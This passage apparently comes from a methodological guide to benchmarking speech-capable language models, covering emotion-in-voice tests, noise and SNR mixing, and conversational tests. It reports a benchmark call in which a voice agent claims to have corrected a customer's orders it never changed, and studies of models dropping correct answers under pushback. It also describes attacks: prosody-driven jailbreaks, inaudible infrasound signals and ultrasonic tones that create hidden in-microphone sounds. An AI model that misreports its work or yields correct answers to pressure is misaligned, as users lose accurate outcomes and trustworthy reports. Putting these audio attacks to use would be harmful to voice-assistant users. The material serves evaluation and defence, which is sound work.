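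When given only the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "neutral", always the right answer in that condition, 96.6% of the time. When given only the recording, it named the actor's emotion 34.9% of the time. Always giving the most common emotion would score 16.9%, so the model did use some information from the voice. Adding the transcript to the recording raised its accuracy to 41.7%, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the recording already contained every word. Seeing neutral words in writing seems to have made Qwen2.5-Omni more likely to answer "neutral".

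LISTEN also has 381 questions about sarcastic television lines, in which the voice contradicts the words. The best score was 42.6%, again from Gemini 2.5 Pro with both inputs, but always giving the most common label would score 39.0%. Chen and colleagues found that models labelled most of these lines as ridicule or frustration, and conclude that the models detect a conflict but don't identify the emotion behind it. That is plausible, though a model that had only learned to associate sitcom dialogue with ridicule would give similar answers. The sarcastic lines also come from a different corpus than the neutral ones, so a difference in scores between the two parts could reflect the material as well as the conflict.

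Pairing every sentence with every tone of voice avoids this. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) does so in its dataset, EMIS, which starts from 104 sentences written by GPT-4.5. Some name an emotion ("I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!"), some imply one and some are neutral. Three speech engines read each sentence in an angry, happy, sad and neutral voice, which makes $104 \times 4 \times 3 = 1{,}248$ files. Four models were told to judge only the tone of voice and ignore the meaning of the words.

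The models mostly followed the words anyway. When the sentence named an emotion, their answers matched the words in 80.2 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and engine, and the voice in 25.0 to 28.9%. Each sentence is spoken in four voices, only one of which agrees with the words, so a model that ignores the voice still matches it exactly a quarter of the time. Audio Flamingo 3 did this on one engine's files, matching the words every time and the voice 25.0% of the time.

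Corrêa and colleagues summarise this with Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Across nearly 5,000 answers, V was 0.65 between the answer and the emotion in the words, and 0.08 between the answer and the emotion in the voice.

Some of the voices were unconvincing, which makes the models look worse than they were, since a model can't be expected to recognise an emotion that most people can't hear. Forty listeners identified the intended emotion in 39.4% of clips from the weakest engine and 62.0% from the best, compared with 70.8% for real recordings. But even on the best engine's files, the models scored far below the listeners whenever the words named an emotion. Those files contained usable cues, because a recogniser trained only to detect vocal emotion got about half of the clips right, although it had the advantage of being trained on recordings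 from the collection that supplied the reference voices.

LISTEN and EMIS tested models from 2025 or earlier. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) builds new conflicts between words and tone from LISTEN, and compares models that use the Whisper speech encoder with models that use other encoders to test whether the preference for words comes from Whisper. The TWIN-SER study found that emotion recognisers with strong results on MELD and two other corpora lost accuracy when tone and words disagreed. A good score on MELD is therefore weak evidence that a model uses tone of voice.

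### Hearing an emotion and acting on it

LISTEN and EMIS test whether a model can name an emotion, while a conversational benchmark tests how it replies. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can do well at one and badly at the other. Its simulated users ask an assistant to find a flight or another service but don't state all their needs. A user who would rather fly by day hears about a night flight and says only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. A good assistant would ask another question before booking.

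Two open models that accept audio found the best option in 14.3% of conversations when they had only the transcript, and in 15.1% when they also had the audio. But in a separate test, the main model could tell from the voice whether the user was satisfied 85% of the time, compared with 92% for human listeners. Success rose to 39.6% when the models had to write down whether the user sounded satisfied before deciding what to do, and to 40.5% when they were told the correct answer to that question.

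A reply that ignores the speaker's tone doesn't prove that the model failed to detect it. A benchmark should give the model each tone file twice, in separate sessions, asking it to name the speaker's emotion in one and simply to reply in the other. If the model names the emotion correctly but replies the same way to every tone, better audio processing probably won't help. Both models in *Hear2Act* are fairly small, and larger ones may do better without the written note.

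Comparing a model's replies can quickly reveal possible cases of this problem. *Sympatheia* (2026), a paper on an emotionally adaptive voice assistant, keeps a neutral question fixed, changes the intended emotion, and measures how similar a system's replies are. Other assistants often gave the same reply, or a lightly edited version, for every emotion. The emotion came from a written instruction, so the assistants didn't need to hear anything. Low similarity isn't a good sign in itself, since random replies also vary.

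### Reading the transcript with the same model

A transcript-only control gives the model the written words and no audio. The audio has added little if the model replies as well to the transcript as to the speech, or gives the same reply in every voice. The control is only informative if the same model is tested on both the transcript and the recording. Developers often use a separate text model for convenience, and Jing and Laban tested how this affects the results.

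Besides MELD, their study of mismatches between words and voice used eNTERFACE, which contains scripted emotional sentences, and MOSEI, which contains unscripted opinions from online videos. They estimated how much a larger mismatch raised the odds that a model would name the wrong emotion, so an odds ratio above 1 means more errors. The table gives the results for OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 per standard deviation of mismatch, after adjusting for the emotion, the length of the clip and several other factors:

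| Corpus | Transcript only | Transcript and audio |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| MELD | 1.11 (could be chance) | 1.15 |
| MOSEI | 1.22 | 1.20 |

The effects are modest. If a model is wrong on 40% of typical utterances, an odds ratio of 1.15 raises that to about 43%.

Jing and Laban conclude that models have trouble combining words and voice when the two disagree. The eNTERFACE results support this, because mismatch increased errors only when the model had the audio. The MOSEI results don't, because mismatch hurt performance just as much without audio. Utterances with a large mismatch may have transcripts that are hard to interpret. The MELD result disappeared when the researchers measured the emotion in the voice with different software.

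To test the shortcut, they gave the same eNTERFACE transcripts to GPT-5.2, a model without audio input. It was about as accurate as gpt-audio-1.5 (83.2% compared with 81.8%), but its odds ratio on the transcripts alone was 1.12, compared with 0.78 for gpt-audio-1.5. A researcher who compared GPT-5.2 on text with gpt-audio-1.5 on speech would change both the model and the input, and couldn't tell which had caused the difference. The 95% intervals for the two odds ratios overlap slightly (0.91 to 1.37 and 0.63 to 0.97), so the result is better evidence of this risk than of a true reversal. On the other two corpora, the models gave similar results.

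For a commercial assistant, the designer should check that the text and voice modes run the same model version. If the company doesn't say, or if the voice model doesn't accept text, a neutral reading of the line is a safer control than a transcript sent to another model.

The control can also show that adding audio lowers accuracy. On MELD, gpt-audio-1.5 named the emotion correctly for 59.7% of utterances from the transcript alone and 58.0% with the audio added. With a longer prompt that included rules for resolving conflicts, adding audio lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 54.0%. Yet the voice should help with many lines in MELD. Jing and Laban found that in 23.9% of the utterances with a large mismatch, the voice indicated the right emotion and the words indicated the wrong one. Lines like their example "Oh, that's so Monica" are the best material for a tone test because the words reveal little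 and could be warm or sarcastic.

### Controls for a change of delivery

Recordings of the same words can differ in more than emotion. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) offer useful controls. They had a synthetic voice read 100 harmful requests in six styles and found that delivery alone could affect whether a model complied.

All six versions of a request have the same transcript, and five of them use the same voice. The researchers equalised the loudness, limited the peaks and excluded clipped audio. They then checked the words with a speech recogniser and removed three requests whose transcripts had a WER of 5% or more. That limit allows no errors in lines of up to 20 words, so it suits CAA's short lines better than the 20% limit mentioned earlier. They also removed one request for poor audio and one duplicate, which left 95. They removed all six versions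 each time, so every later comparison covers the same 95 requests. CAA compares 120 tone files with a clean score for the whole benchmark, so the two sides of its comparison cover different sets of items.

The main voice couldn't produce the sixth style convincingly, so that style needed a different speaker. Qian and Li kept those files but reported the pooled result with and without them, which is a sensible compromise when a voice lacks a style. If the two results differ, readers can see that the change of speaker may be responsible.

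These controls don't show which feature of the voice matters, because an angry reading differs from a neutral one in pitch, speed and emphasis at once, as Qian and Li note. To test speed alone, a designer could play the neutral reading faster without altering its pitch. A recogniser's transcript is also only a partial check, since the model under test may mishear words that the recogniser gets right. Asking the model to repeat the sentence in a separate session would catch some of those cases.

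### Crossing words and voice

The clearest way to compare the influence of words and voice is to vary both. In a two-by-two design, each item has a neutral and an emotional wording, and the synthetic voice reads each wording in a neutral and an emotional tone. For example, the neutral wording might be "My sister is moving to Leeds in May", the emotional wording "I'm heartbroken that my sister is moving to Leeds in May", and the emotional tone sad.

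Raters who don't know which version the model heard then score how sympathetic each reply is, from 1 to 5. Here the score records how the model reacted, so a high number isn't always better. Suppose that the averages over many such items are:

| | Neutral voice | Sad voice |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Emotional words | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Write $s_{wv}$ for the score with wording $w$ and voice $v$, using $n$ for neutral and $e$ for emotional. The average effect of the voice is

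$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{ne}-s_{nn})+(s_{ee}-s_{en})\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.4+0.1)=0.25,$$

and the average effect of the words is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{en}-s_{nn})+(s_{ee}-s_{ne})\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}(2.2+1.9)=2.05.$$

This model reacts about eight times as strongly to emotional words as to an emotional voice. The interaction, which is the difference between the two voice effects, is $0.1-0.4=-0.3$. The sad voice has less effect when the speaker has already said that she is heartbroken, which is reasonable because the voice then adds little information.

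*Hear2Act* found a similar pattern with real models. Telling five text models whether the user was satisfied raised success by 36.8 points when the user had not stated the need in words, but by only 6.3 points when the user had. A tone test made up of emotional sentences would therefore miss most of what the voice can contribute. CAA has this weakness to an unknown degree, because all of its tone files come from lines that MELD's annotators had labelled with an emotion, and many of those lines already express emotion in their wording.

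The designer should look first at the top row of the table. A model that used the speaker's tone well might score 1.8 for the neutral voice and 3.5 for the sad one, even though the words are identical. Before interpreting the 0.4 in the example, the designer should compare it with the difference in score between two neutral readings of the same sentence. If that difference is 0.3, the tone of voice has had almost no effect.

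All four cells also need the same lines, raters and number of attempts. The number of attempts may differ between cells in Qian and Li's two-by-two table. Its count for neutral words in an emotional voice matches the pooled count from six attempts per request, while its count for neutral words in a neutral voice matches their single-attempt result. If the number of attempts does differ, some of the apparent effect of the voice comes from the extra attempts.

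## Adding audible and inaudible noise

Noise is the easiest alteration to produce. Software adds the sample values of a noise recording to those of the clean rendering, so the words, voice and timing stay the same. But the designer can easily get the amount of noise wrong. If the designer tries to add a tone outside the range of hearing, the file may not even contain that tone.

### Setting the noise level

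Let $x$ be the clean rendering, $n$ a noise excerpt of the same length and $y$ the altered rendering. Then

$$y = x + g\,n,$$

where $g$ is a fixed multiplier that makes the noise louder or quieter. The designer chooses $g$ to reach a target SNR, the power of the speech relative to the noise in decibels. If $x_{\text{rms}}$ and $n_{\text{rms}}$ are the levels of the two recordings (the square root of the average squared sample value),

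$$\text{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{x_{\text{rms}}}{g\,n_{\text{rms}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{x_{\text{rms}}}{n_{\text{rms}}}\,10^{-\text{SNR}/20}.$$

Suppose the speech level is 0.1, the noise level is 0.05 and the target is 10 dB. Then $g = 2 \times 10^{-0.5} \approx 0.63$, and the speech has ten times the power of the scaled noise. For a target of 0 dB, where the two have equal power, $g$ is 2.

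The speech level should again exclude silences. If half of a file is silent and the software counts that half, the SNR during the words is 13 dB instead of the target of 10 dB.

A brief noise is stronger while it lasts than its average over the file, by 6 dB for a car horn that sounds for one second out of four. It may also cover the most important word or fall in a pause. The designer should therefore record which part of the noise recording each file contains. *UDSS-BWE* (2026), a paper on restoring missing high frequencies in speech, logs the noise type, SNR and excerpt position for every clip. It also loops noise recordings without blending the joins, which can leave a click at each one, so a short fade is safer.

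*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognisers, rescales each noisy clip after mixing to match the level of the original. This lowers the speech by 0.4 dB when the SNR is 10 dB and by 3 dB when it is 0 dB, so the voice gets quieter as the noise gets stronger. For a robustness benchmark, it is better to keep the speech level constant and leave enough headroom for the noise.

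Yang and colleagues don't report an SNR for CAA. They adjusted the noise until the speaker's voice "remained clear", which can allow different amounts of noise for different sounds. Birdsong is mostly higher in pitch than speech, so it can be quite strong before it hides any words, while a chattering crowd of the same power covers them. A stated SNR would let another team reproduce the condition. It also helps to change only the noise. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026), a test of voice agents, controls background noise separately from accent and connection quality to measure the effect of each.

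CAA's missing figures may be recoverable, because the benchmark includes both the clean and the noisy version of each line. Subtracting the clean version from the noisy one leaves the noise, $y - x = g\,n$, and the SNR can then be calculated from the levels of the clean speech and the noise. This works only if the files are aligned and nobody rescaled or compressed them after mixing.

Papers should state what a noise level is measured against, so that readers don't have to guess. Jin and colleagues tested recognisers on their research discussions with "-10dB background white noise". This could mean an SNR of -10 dB, with noise at ten times the power of the speech, or noise 10 dB below the speech, at a tenth of its power. The second reading is more likely, because one recogniser's WER on the Australian speaker rose only from 5.1% to 10.9%.

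### Testing several levels

Testing at a single SNR can give a misleading impression of how well a model copes with noise. *The Talking Robot* (2026), a paper on communication between machines by sound, tested the Whisper recogniser on synthetic speech mixed with noise. Whisper got 5.4% of characters wrong at 10 dB, 7.6% at 5 dB and 35.8% at 0 dB. It would therefore seem fairly robust to noise if tested only at 5 dB, but not if tested only at 0 dB.

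The ranking of two models can also depend on the level. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) compared versions of the smallest Whisper model on Javanese speech, one trained on clean recordings and another on noisy ones:

| SNR | WER, trained on clean speech | WER, trained on noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60.4% | 65.1% |
| 10 dB | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 5 dB | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| 0 dB | 101.5% | 90.9% |
| −10 dB | 148.9% | 108.6% |
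| −20 dB | 121.8% | 108.6% |

Training on noise helped at 5 dB and below but slightly hurt accuracy at 10 dB and above. The last rows also show why extreme noise levels are of little use. WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. The first recogniser made fewer errors at −20 dB than at −10 dB, probably because it inserted fewer words, but users wouldn't notice the improvement.

The gap between models and human listeners also depends on the level. *MSI-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can pick up information from a voice in the background while someone else speaks in the foreground. It mixes the same 96 cases at seven levels, with the background voice ranging from 8 dB stronger than the foreground to 8 dB weaker. Across that range, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 62.5% to 15.6%, and three hired listeners fell from an average of 98.5% to 15.5%. The model appears to hear as well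 as people do at the hardest level, although it is 36 points behind them at the easiest.

For short conversational lines, 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB would be reasonable. *SQuTR* (2026), a benchmark of spoken search queries, uses 20, 10 and 0 dB, but Whisper's errors rise sharply between 5 and 0 dB, which is a good reason to add 5. The designer can also add −5 dB if listeners can still write down the words. Each line should use the same noise excerpt at every level, so that only $g$ changes.

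The benchmark can summarise the resulting curve as the SNR at which replies lose a fixed amount of quality. Suppose a model's coherence rating is 4.2 without noise, 4.0 at 10 dB and 3.6 at 5 dB. Linear interpolation between the last two values puts a half-point loss, a rating of 3.7, at about 6 dB. Another model that loses half a point only at 1 dB withstands noise about three times as powerful.

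### Natural, industrial and human noise

CAA's audible noises come in three kinds. Natural noise includes birdsong, wind and thunder. Industrial noise includes car horns, machinery and colliding objects, and human noise includes chatter, shouting and laughter. Each kind has 120 files, 40 from each source of dialogue, so every line has only one kind of audible noise. The lines are also split between the two inaudible tones, 180 for each. These are the coherence ratings from CAA's model judge:

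| Model | Clean | Natural | Industrial | Human | 15 Hz tone | 22,000 Hz tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 2.39 | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.86 |
| SALMONN | 2.13 | 1.48 | 1.64 | 1.84 | 1.56 | 1.82 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.46 | 2.31 | 2.50 | 2.78 | 2.41 | 3.04 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.50 | 2.72 | 3.11 | 2.95 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.58 | 2.42 | 3.21 | 3.10 | 2.78 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | 4.45 | 2.57 | 3.01 | 3.37 | 3.02 | 2.70 |

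Yang and colleagues conclude that natural noise does the most damage overall, and every model except SpeechGPT does score lowest on it among the audible noises. But the three columns cover different lines, probably at different SNRs, so the natural noises may have been stronger or added to lines that were harder to answer.

CAA's ratings of grammar and flow give a more specific reason for doubt. The judge also scored each reply on these from 1 to 5, and for five of the six models, natural noise and the 15 Hz tone had the two lowest ratings of the eight alterations. GPT-4o scored 3.41 with natural noise and 3.89 with the tone, but between 4.78 and 4.85 with everything else. Birdsong could make a model misunderstand a remark, but it is odd that it would make the model write worse sentences when car horns and shouting don't.

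The choice of lines may contribute to the pattern, but difficult lines alone can't explain it. The changed-word files cover all 360 lines, and GPT-4o's grammar ratings for them averaged 4.80. If the 120 natural-noise lines had also averaged 3.41 in those files, the other 240 would have needed an average of about 5.5, which is above the scale's maximum of 5.

A more likely explanation is that the files or replies were faulty for the same batch of lines in both conditions. If a blank reply scores 1 and a normal GPT-4o reply scores 4.80, about 44 blank replies with natural noise and about 43 with the tone would produce GPT-4o's two averages. The same calculation, using each model's own rating for changed words, gives 41 and 37 for Gemini, 31 and 32 for Qwen2-Audio, 26 and 28 for LLaMA-Omni, and 35 and 41 for SALMONN. One would expect similar counts if the same lines had failed in both conditions.

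If so, the ranking of noises changes. Without 44 replies that scored 1 for coherence, GPT-4o's rating for natural noise would be about 3.5 instead of 2.57, higher than its ratings for industrial or human noise.

This is an inference from averages. A real acoustic effect is also possible, since wind and thunder contain strong low frequencies, as the 15 Hz tone does. Anyone with the released files can listen to the lines that have both natural noise and the tone, and check whether a current model gives blank or strange replies to those lines in particular.

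Results from other studies differ on how much the kind of noise matters. In *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a benchmark of Mandarin conversation, white noise at an SNR of −5 dB lowered the average reply score of the open model Freeze-Omni from 3.48 to 2.95, and recorded background noise at the same SNR lowered it to 2.33. The two kinds of noise had nearly the same effect on MiniCPM-o 2.6, whose score fell from 3.57 to 3.18 with white noise and to 3.02 with background noise.

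Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, found almost no difference in accuracy between noise categories very similar to CAA's. They tested six models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni, on questions about speech, music and other sounds. Averaged over all models and question types, accuracy was 70.7% with clean audio, 58.6% with natural noise, 59.1% with mechanical noise and 59.1% with human noise.

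However, each category consisted of a single recording, so the study only compares three recordings. The noise may also have been too strong to reveal a difference. Its level was 4. The paper doesn't state the scale, but on the common scale from −1 to 1, the noise would be 32 dB above speech at 0.1. No one could follow speech under those conditions, and the models may have answered from the wording of the questions.

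Background speech is a special case because the model has to decide whom to answer. In *AV-Dialog* (2025), an audio-only model had a WER of 18.0% on clean speech, 60.2% with background music and chatter, and 76.3% with one to four other speakers over the same range of SNRs. Competing speech can also make the reply incoherent. *Noise Adaptive Streaming Audio-Visual Speech Token Enhancement* (2026) gives an example from Moshi, an open model that listens and speaks at the same time. When a user asked about the relationship between greenhouse gases and the planet while another voice spoke 5 dB more quietly, Moshi answered, "The exact relationship between six and five is subtlely of one."

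CAA's human category combines chatter with laughter and shouting. A designer should separate intelligible speech from the other human sounds and use several recordings of each kind of noise, so that one unusual horn or laugh doesn't determine the result.

### What happens to a 22,000 Hz tone

People hear sounds from roughly 20 to 20,000 Hz. CAA's inaudible tones lie just outside that range, at 15 Hz (infrasound) and 22,000 Hz (ultrasound). Yang and colleagues generated them with software and added them to the clean renderings, so the tones never passed through the air or a microphone.

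The high tone should never reach most speech models. *MRMAD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models judge audio quality, converted all its clips to 16 kHz because current models commonly use that sampling rate. Audio sampled at 16 kHz can't represent frequencies above 8,000 Hz, so proper filtering removes the tone and the model receives the clean rendering.

The tone may not have been at 22,000 Hz even in the original file. Software creates a tone of frequency $f$ by calculating $\sin(2\pi f k/f_s)$ for each sample number $k$, where $f_s$ is the sampling rate. Raising or lowering $f$ by exactly $f_s$ adds or removes whole turns of the sine wave, which leaves every sample unchanged. A tone above half the sampling rate is therefore indistinguishable from one at

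$$f_{\text{alias}} = |f - m f_s|,$$

where $m$ is the whole number that gives the lowest result. This effect is called aliasing. For a 22,000 Hz tone, the outcome depends on the file:

| Sampling rate of the file | Frequency that the file contains | After correct conversion to 16 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 48,000 Hz | 22,000 Hz, inaudible | No tone |
| 44,100 Hz | 22,000 Hz, inaudible | No tone |
| 24,000 Hz | 2,000 Hz, audible | 2,000 Hz |
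| 16,000 Hz | 6,000 Hz, audible | 6,000 Hz |

In the last two rows, the intended ultrasound is a whistle in the middle of the speech range. A later filter can't remove it without also removing speech, because nothing in the file shows that the tone was meant to be higher. Even a correct 48 kHz file produces a 6,000 Hz whistle if software converts it by keeping every third sample without filtering first.

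CAA's paper and appendix don't give the sampling rate. Microsoft's speech service can produce 16 kHz files, and its sample request does so, so aliasing is a real possibility. The released scripts or the properties of any released file should show the rate.

In the published scores for all four open models, replies to the ultrasonic files were more similar to the clean replies than replies to any other altered files were. LLaMA-Omni's average similarity was 0.79 for the ultrasonic files and 0.63 for the 15 Hz tone. This would make sense if the files had a high sampling rate and the models' software filtered the ultrasonic tone out, although the tone might also have survived as a harmless whistle.

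GPT-4o and Gemini don't fit this pattern. GPT-4o's coherence fell by 1.75 points with ultrasound, more than with industrial or human noise. In CAA's printed example, Gemini's reply was a request for what the speaker had said, as if it had received no intelligible speech. The companies' servers may have converted the files badly or lowered the volume of the whole recording because of the strong tone, so the scores are poor evidence that these models are sensitive to ultrasound itself.

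### How a 15 Hz tone can distort or quieten speech

A 16 kHz file can represent a 15 Hz tone accurately, so ordinary conversion may not remove it. Speech encoders often analyse sound in windows of about 25 milliseconds, which is less than half a cycle at 15 Hz. Within each window, the tone appears as a slope or a shift in the waveform, and part of its energy can spread into the frequencies the encoder uses for speech.

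The tone can also damage the speech before any model receives it, because even an inaudible tone uses up the range of values that the file can store. Yang and colleagues made the inaudible sounds louder, reasoning that listeners wouldn't hear them.

If the speech peaks at 0.5 and the tone at 0.8, their sum can reach 1.3, and the software clips whatever exceeds the usual limit of 1. The tone leaves too little room for the loudest parts of the speech more than half of the time. The distortion comes and goes 30 times per second, once for each peak and trough of the tone, and it is audible even though the tone isn't. In *VocalBench-zh*, clipping without any added noise lowered Freeze-Omni's score from 3.48 to 1.96.

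Some software avoids clipping by peak normalisation, which scales the whole file so that its highest value fits. Here it divides everything by 1.3, which makes the speech 2.3 dB quieter. Rescaling the file to its original average level makes the speech much quieter still, because the average includes the inaudible tone. For speech at a level of 0.1, the drop is about 15 dB.

Zhang and colleagues offer the best evidence so far that inaudible sound can affect recent models. Their signal varies in frequency between 5 and 20 Hz and pauses at intervals. It lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on the audio questions from 73.7% to 58.3%, and the open model Step-Audio 2 mini's score on recognising emotions from 75% to 8%. On a scale from 1 to 7, 112 student volunteers rated the noise at 1.33 and clean audio at 1.17. On Qwen3-Omni, the signal lowered performance more than a fixed-frequency tone did, so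 CAA's steady tone is probably a weaker test.

The study doesn't separate the effect of low frequencies from the effect of changes to the file. All of its added sounds had a level of 4. On the scale from −1 to 1, even a steady tone at that level peaks at 5.7, so saving it in a normal audio file would require severe clipping or a large reduction in volume. The volunteers gave low ratings for audibility, so they probably didn't hear severe clipping, but quieter speech might explain some of the lost accuracy.

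The study's measure of leakage into the audible range can also understate how strong the leakage is relative to the speech. At most 0.08% of the added energy lay above 20 Hz, but for an added signal with a level of 4, that share has a level of about 0.11, roughly the same as the speech in the earlier example, though much of it may lie just above 20 Hz, where hearing is poor. It would be more useful to compare the audible part with the speech than with the rest of the added signal.

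### Sound in the air

Real ultrasound can affect a voice assistant through the microphone's hardware. A microphone's output is roughly $a\,p + b\,p^2$, where $p$ is the air pressure and $b$ is small. When two strong tones at frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$ arrive together, the squared term creates a new tone at the difference, $|f_1 - f_2|$. For example, tones at 30,000 and 31,000 Hz produce one at 1,000 Hz inside the microphone, although nobody in the room hears it. The filter before digital conversion can't remove this tone because it lies within the speech range.

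A single steady tone doesn't have this effect, because squaring a 22,000 Hz tone produces only a constant offset and a tone at 44,000 Hz. CAA's ultrasonic files therefore don't test this weakness, and wouldn't even if played through a suitable loudspeaker. Testing it requires recordings made with real devices under controlled conditions, and that test belongs in the separate track for optimised attacks.

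Microphones can also pick up infrasound. Zhang and colleagues cite measurements in which small microphones responded to sounds as low as 0.5 Hz, and smartphones recorded the low-frequency sound of explosions, though much weakened. Ordinary phone and laptop speakers can't produce such low sounds at high power, so an attacker would need special equipment. Zhang and colleagues simulated what the microphone receives and did not test the whole path through the air.

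### Controls for added sound

The designer should first plot each altered file's spectrum, its energy at each frequency, before and after converting the file to the model's sampling rate. A correctly made 22,000 Hz tone appears only in the plot from before conversion. A narrow peak at 2,000 or 6,000 Hz means the tone has become audible. For a commercial model, uploading a file already at 16 kHz leaves less of the conversion to the company.

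A processing-only control measures how much damage comes from handling the file. The clean rendering goes through the same steps as the altered file, including any conversion and compression, but with $g$ set to zero. The final change in volume must also match. If software divided the altered file by 1.3, the designer should divide the control by 1.3 too, because automatic normalisation would scale a file without the tone differently. Suppose that replies average 4.1 for the untouched rendering, 3.5 for the control and 3.4 with the tone. Then the processing lowered the average by 0.6 points and the tone lowered it by only another 0.1. This control doesn't reproduce clipping, which depends on the tone, so the designer should reject any altered file that contains clipped samples.

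Listeners then need to check that the tone is inaudible in the version that the model receives. In each trial, they hear the control and the altered file in random order through good headphones, and say which one contains the added sound. A listener who guesses has only about a 2% chance of getting at least 10 of 12 trials right. If several listeners do that well, the file should be classed as audible noise. The listeners should also transcribe the files with audible noise, so that the designer doesn't blame a model for missing words that people can't hear either.

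Finally, every noise type should use the same lines, so that a difference in results between birdsong and car horns could not come from the sentences. CAA's noise conditions contain 720 files, 360 with audible noise and 360 with a tone. The same number would cover 120 lines in six versions each: natural, industrial and human noise, the two tones, and the processing-only control. Testing the three audible noises at four SNRs instead of one would raise the total to 1,800 files.

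## Testing whole conversations

CAA's short, self-contained lines can't show how a model copes with an ordinary phone call.

Ray and colleagues print one such call from τ-Voice, their benchmark of simulated customer service. The caller wants to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address. The voice agent first searches for her account with an email address she never gave, then finds her by name and zip code. It offers a 500-piece puzzle, and she says "Yes, please" over a muffled line. The agent stays silent for about five seconds, so she moves on to her address. The agent never exchanges the puzzle. It corrects the address on her profile but not on her two orders, though it claims to have corrected those too, so it makes only one of the four changes the task requires.

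A single-line test might catch the silence after "Yes, please", but not its consequences. It also leaves out callers who correct themselves or interrupt, other people in the room, and mistakes that a model repeats for the rest of the call.

### Three levels of design

Each step towards a real conversation takes some control away from the designer:

| Design | What it adds | What the designer controls | What the designer loses |
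|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | A direct comparison of clean and altered speech | Everything the model receives | All context |
| Fixed dialogue history with an altered last turn | A test of whether the model uses earlier turns | Every user turn, and the earlier replies if they are scripted | The caller's reactions |
| Live simulated caller | Corrections, interruptions and completed tasks | The caller's goal, voice and background sound | Identical wording across runs |

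With a fixed history, the designer has to decide whose replies it includes. Scripted replies give every model the same context, so a difference in the final reply comes from the last turn or from chance. However, a model may have to continue from a reply it would never have given. Using the model's own replies avoids this and lets its mistakes carry forward, but each model then has a slightly different conversation.

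### Pushback after a correct answer

One extra turn is enough to test a model under conversational pressure. In *Benchmarking Gaslighting Attacks Against Speech Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a model a recording and a multiple-choice question about it, such as which emotion the speaker expressed. If the model answered correctly, they sent a message meant to undermine the answer. They used more than 10,000 questions from five datasets, including MELD, and tested GPT-4o's audio version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and DiVA.

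The table shows the average fall in accuracy for each kind of pushback, calculated from the published results with equal weight for each model and dataset:

| Pushback | Example from the prompts | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | "Truly astonishing how confidently wrong you can be!" | 23 |
| Distraction | Advice to use intuition instead of analysing the speech | 31 |
| Anger | "How can you make such a ridiculous mistake?" | 35 |
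| Polite doubt | "Hmm... are you sure this is the best answer?" | 36 |
| Appeal to authority | A professor's supposed support for a different answer | 44 |

The paper's headline figure is an average drop of 24.3%, but its detailed results imply an average drop of about 34 points, from 62% to 28%. Weighting the datasets by size doesn't explain the discrepancy, since it still gives a drop of 33 points.

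Both figures probably overstate how easily the models give in to pressure. The user ends the sample prompt for anger by asking for another option, and suggests one in those for polite doubt and authority. A model that follows the user's instructions will get the question wrong even if the anger or authority has no effect. Sarcasm, which caused the smallest drop, is a fairer test because the user only demands the answer again in its sample prompt.

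The pushback was also written rather than spoken. The audio was the same in both stages, so the "angry" condition tests angry wording, not an angry voice. To test tone of voice, a designer could synthesize the same objection in a neutral and an angry tone.

Selecting only correct first answers creates a further problem. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, and a model that guesses again will often miss. This is regression to the mean. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. If the two answers were independent, the share of questions answered correctly would fall from

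$$\mathbb{E}[p] \quad\text{to}\quad \mathbb{E}[p^2],$$

because only questions answered correctly both times still count. Suppose that $p$ is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.3 for the rest. Accuracy then falls from 60% to 45% with no pressure at all.

The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that can see its first answer tends to repeat it. This effect also can't explain the most extreme results. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on MELD fell from 41% to between 0 and 1% after anger, polite doubt and authority, which is worse than guessing. Most of that fall must come from the pushback or from the request for a different option.

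Wu and colleagues don't report a control with a neutral turn, such as "Please answer again", followed by the same options. If a model abandons 40% of its correct answers after an angry message and 12% after the neutral one, the angry message accounts for 28 of the 40 percentage points.

*Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026), a similar study of models that process video, provides a partial substitute. It repeated the test at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. After pushback, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by 5.9 points with default settings and by 3.7 points at temperature 0. For Qwen3-VL, an open model, the drops were 42.1 and 33.8 points. Most of each drop remained at temperature 0, so random variation was not the main cause. But even a model with no randomness may treat any repeated question as a hint that it was wrong, and measuring that effect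 requires a neutral turn.

Designers should also challenge wrong answers with good evidence, such as a reminder of what the speaker said, and count how often the model corrects them. Otherwise, a model that never changes its answers would get a perfect score.

Counting apologies is a poor way to measure how often a model gives in to pushback. On MMAU, a general audio test, Wu and colleagues counted apologies or refusals from Qwen2.5-Omni on 30 of 1,000 questions and from DiVA on 824. Yet Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 82% to between 34% and 55%, depending on the pushback, and when it changed its answer, it usually did so without apologising.

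### Interruptions by another person

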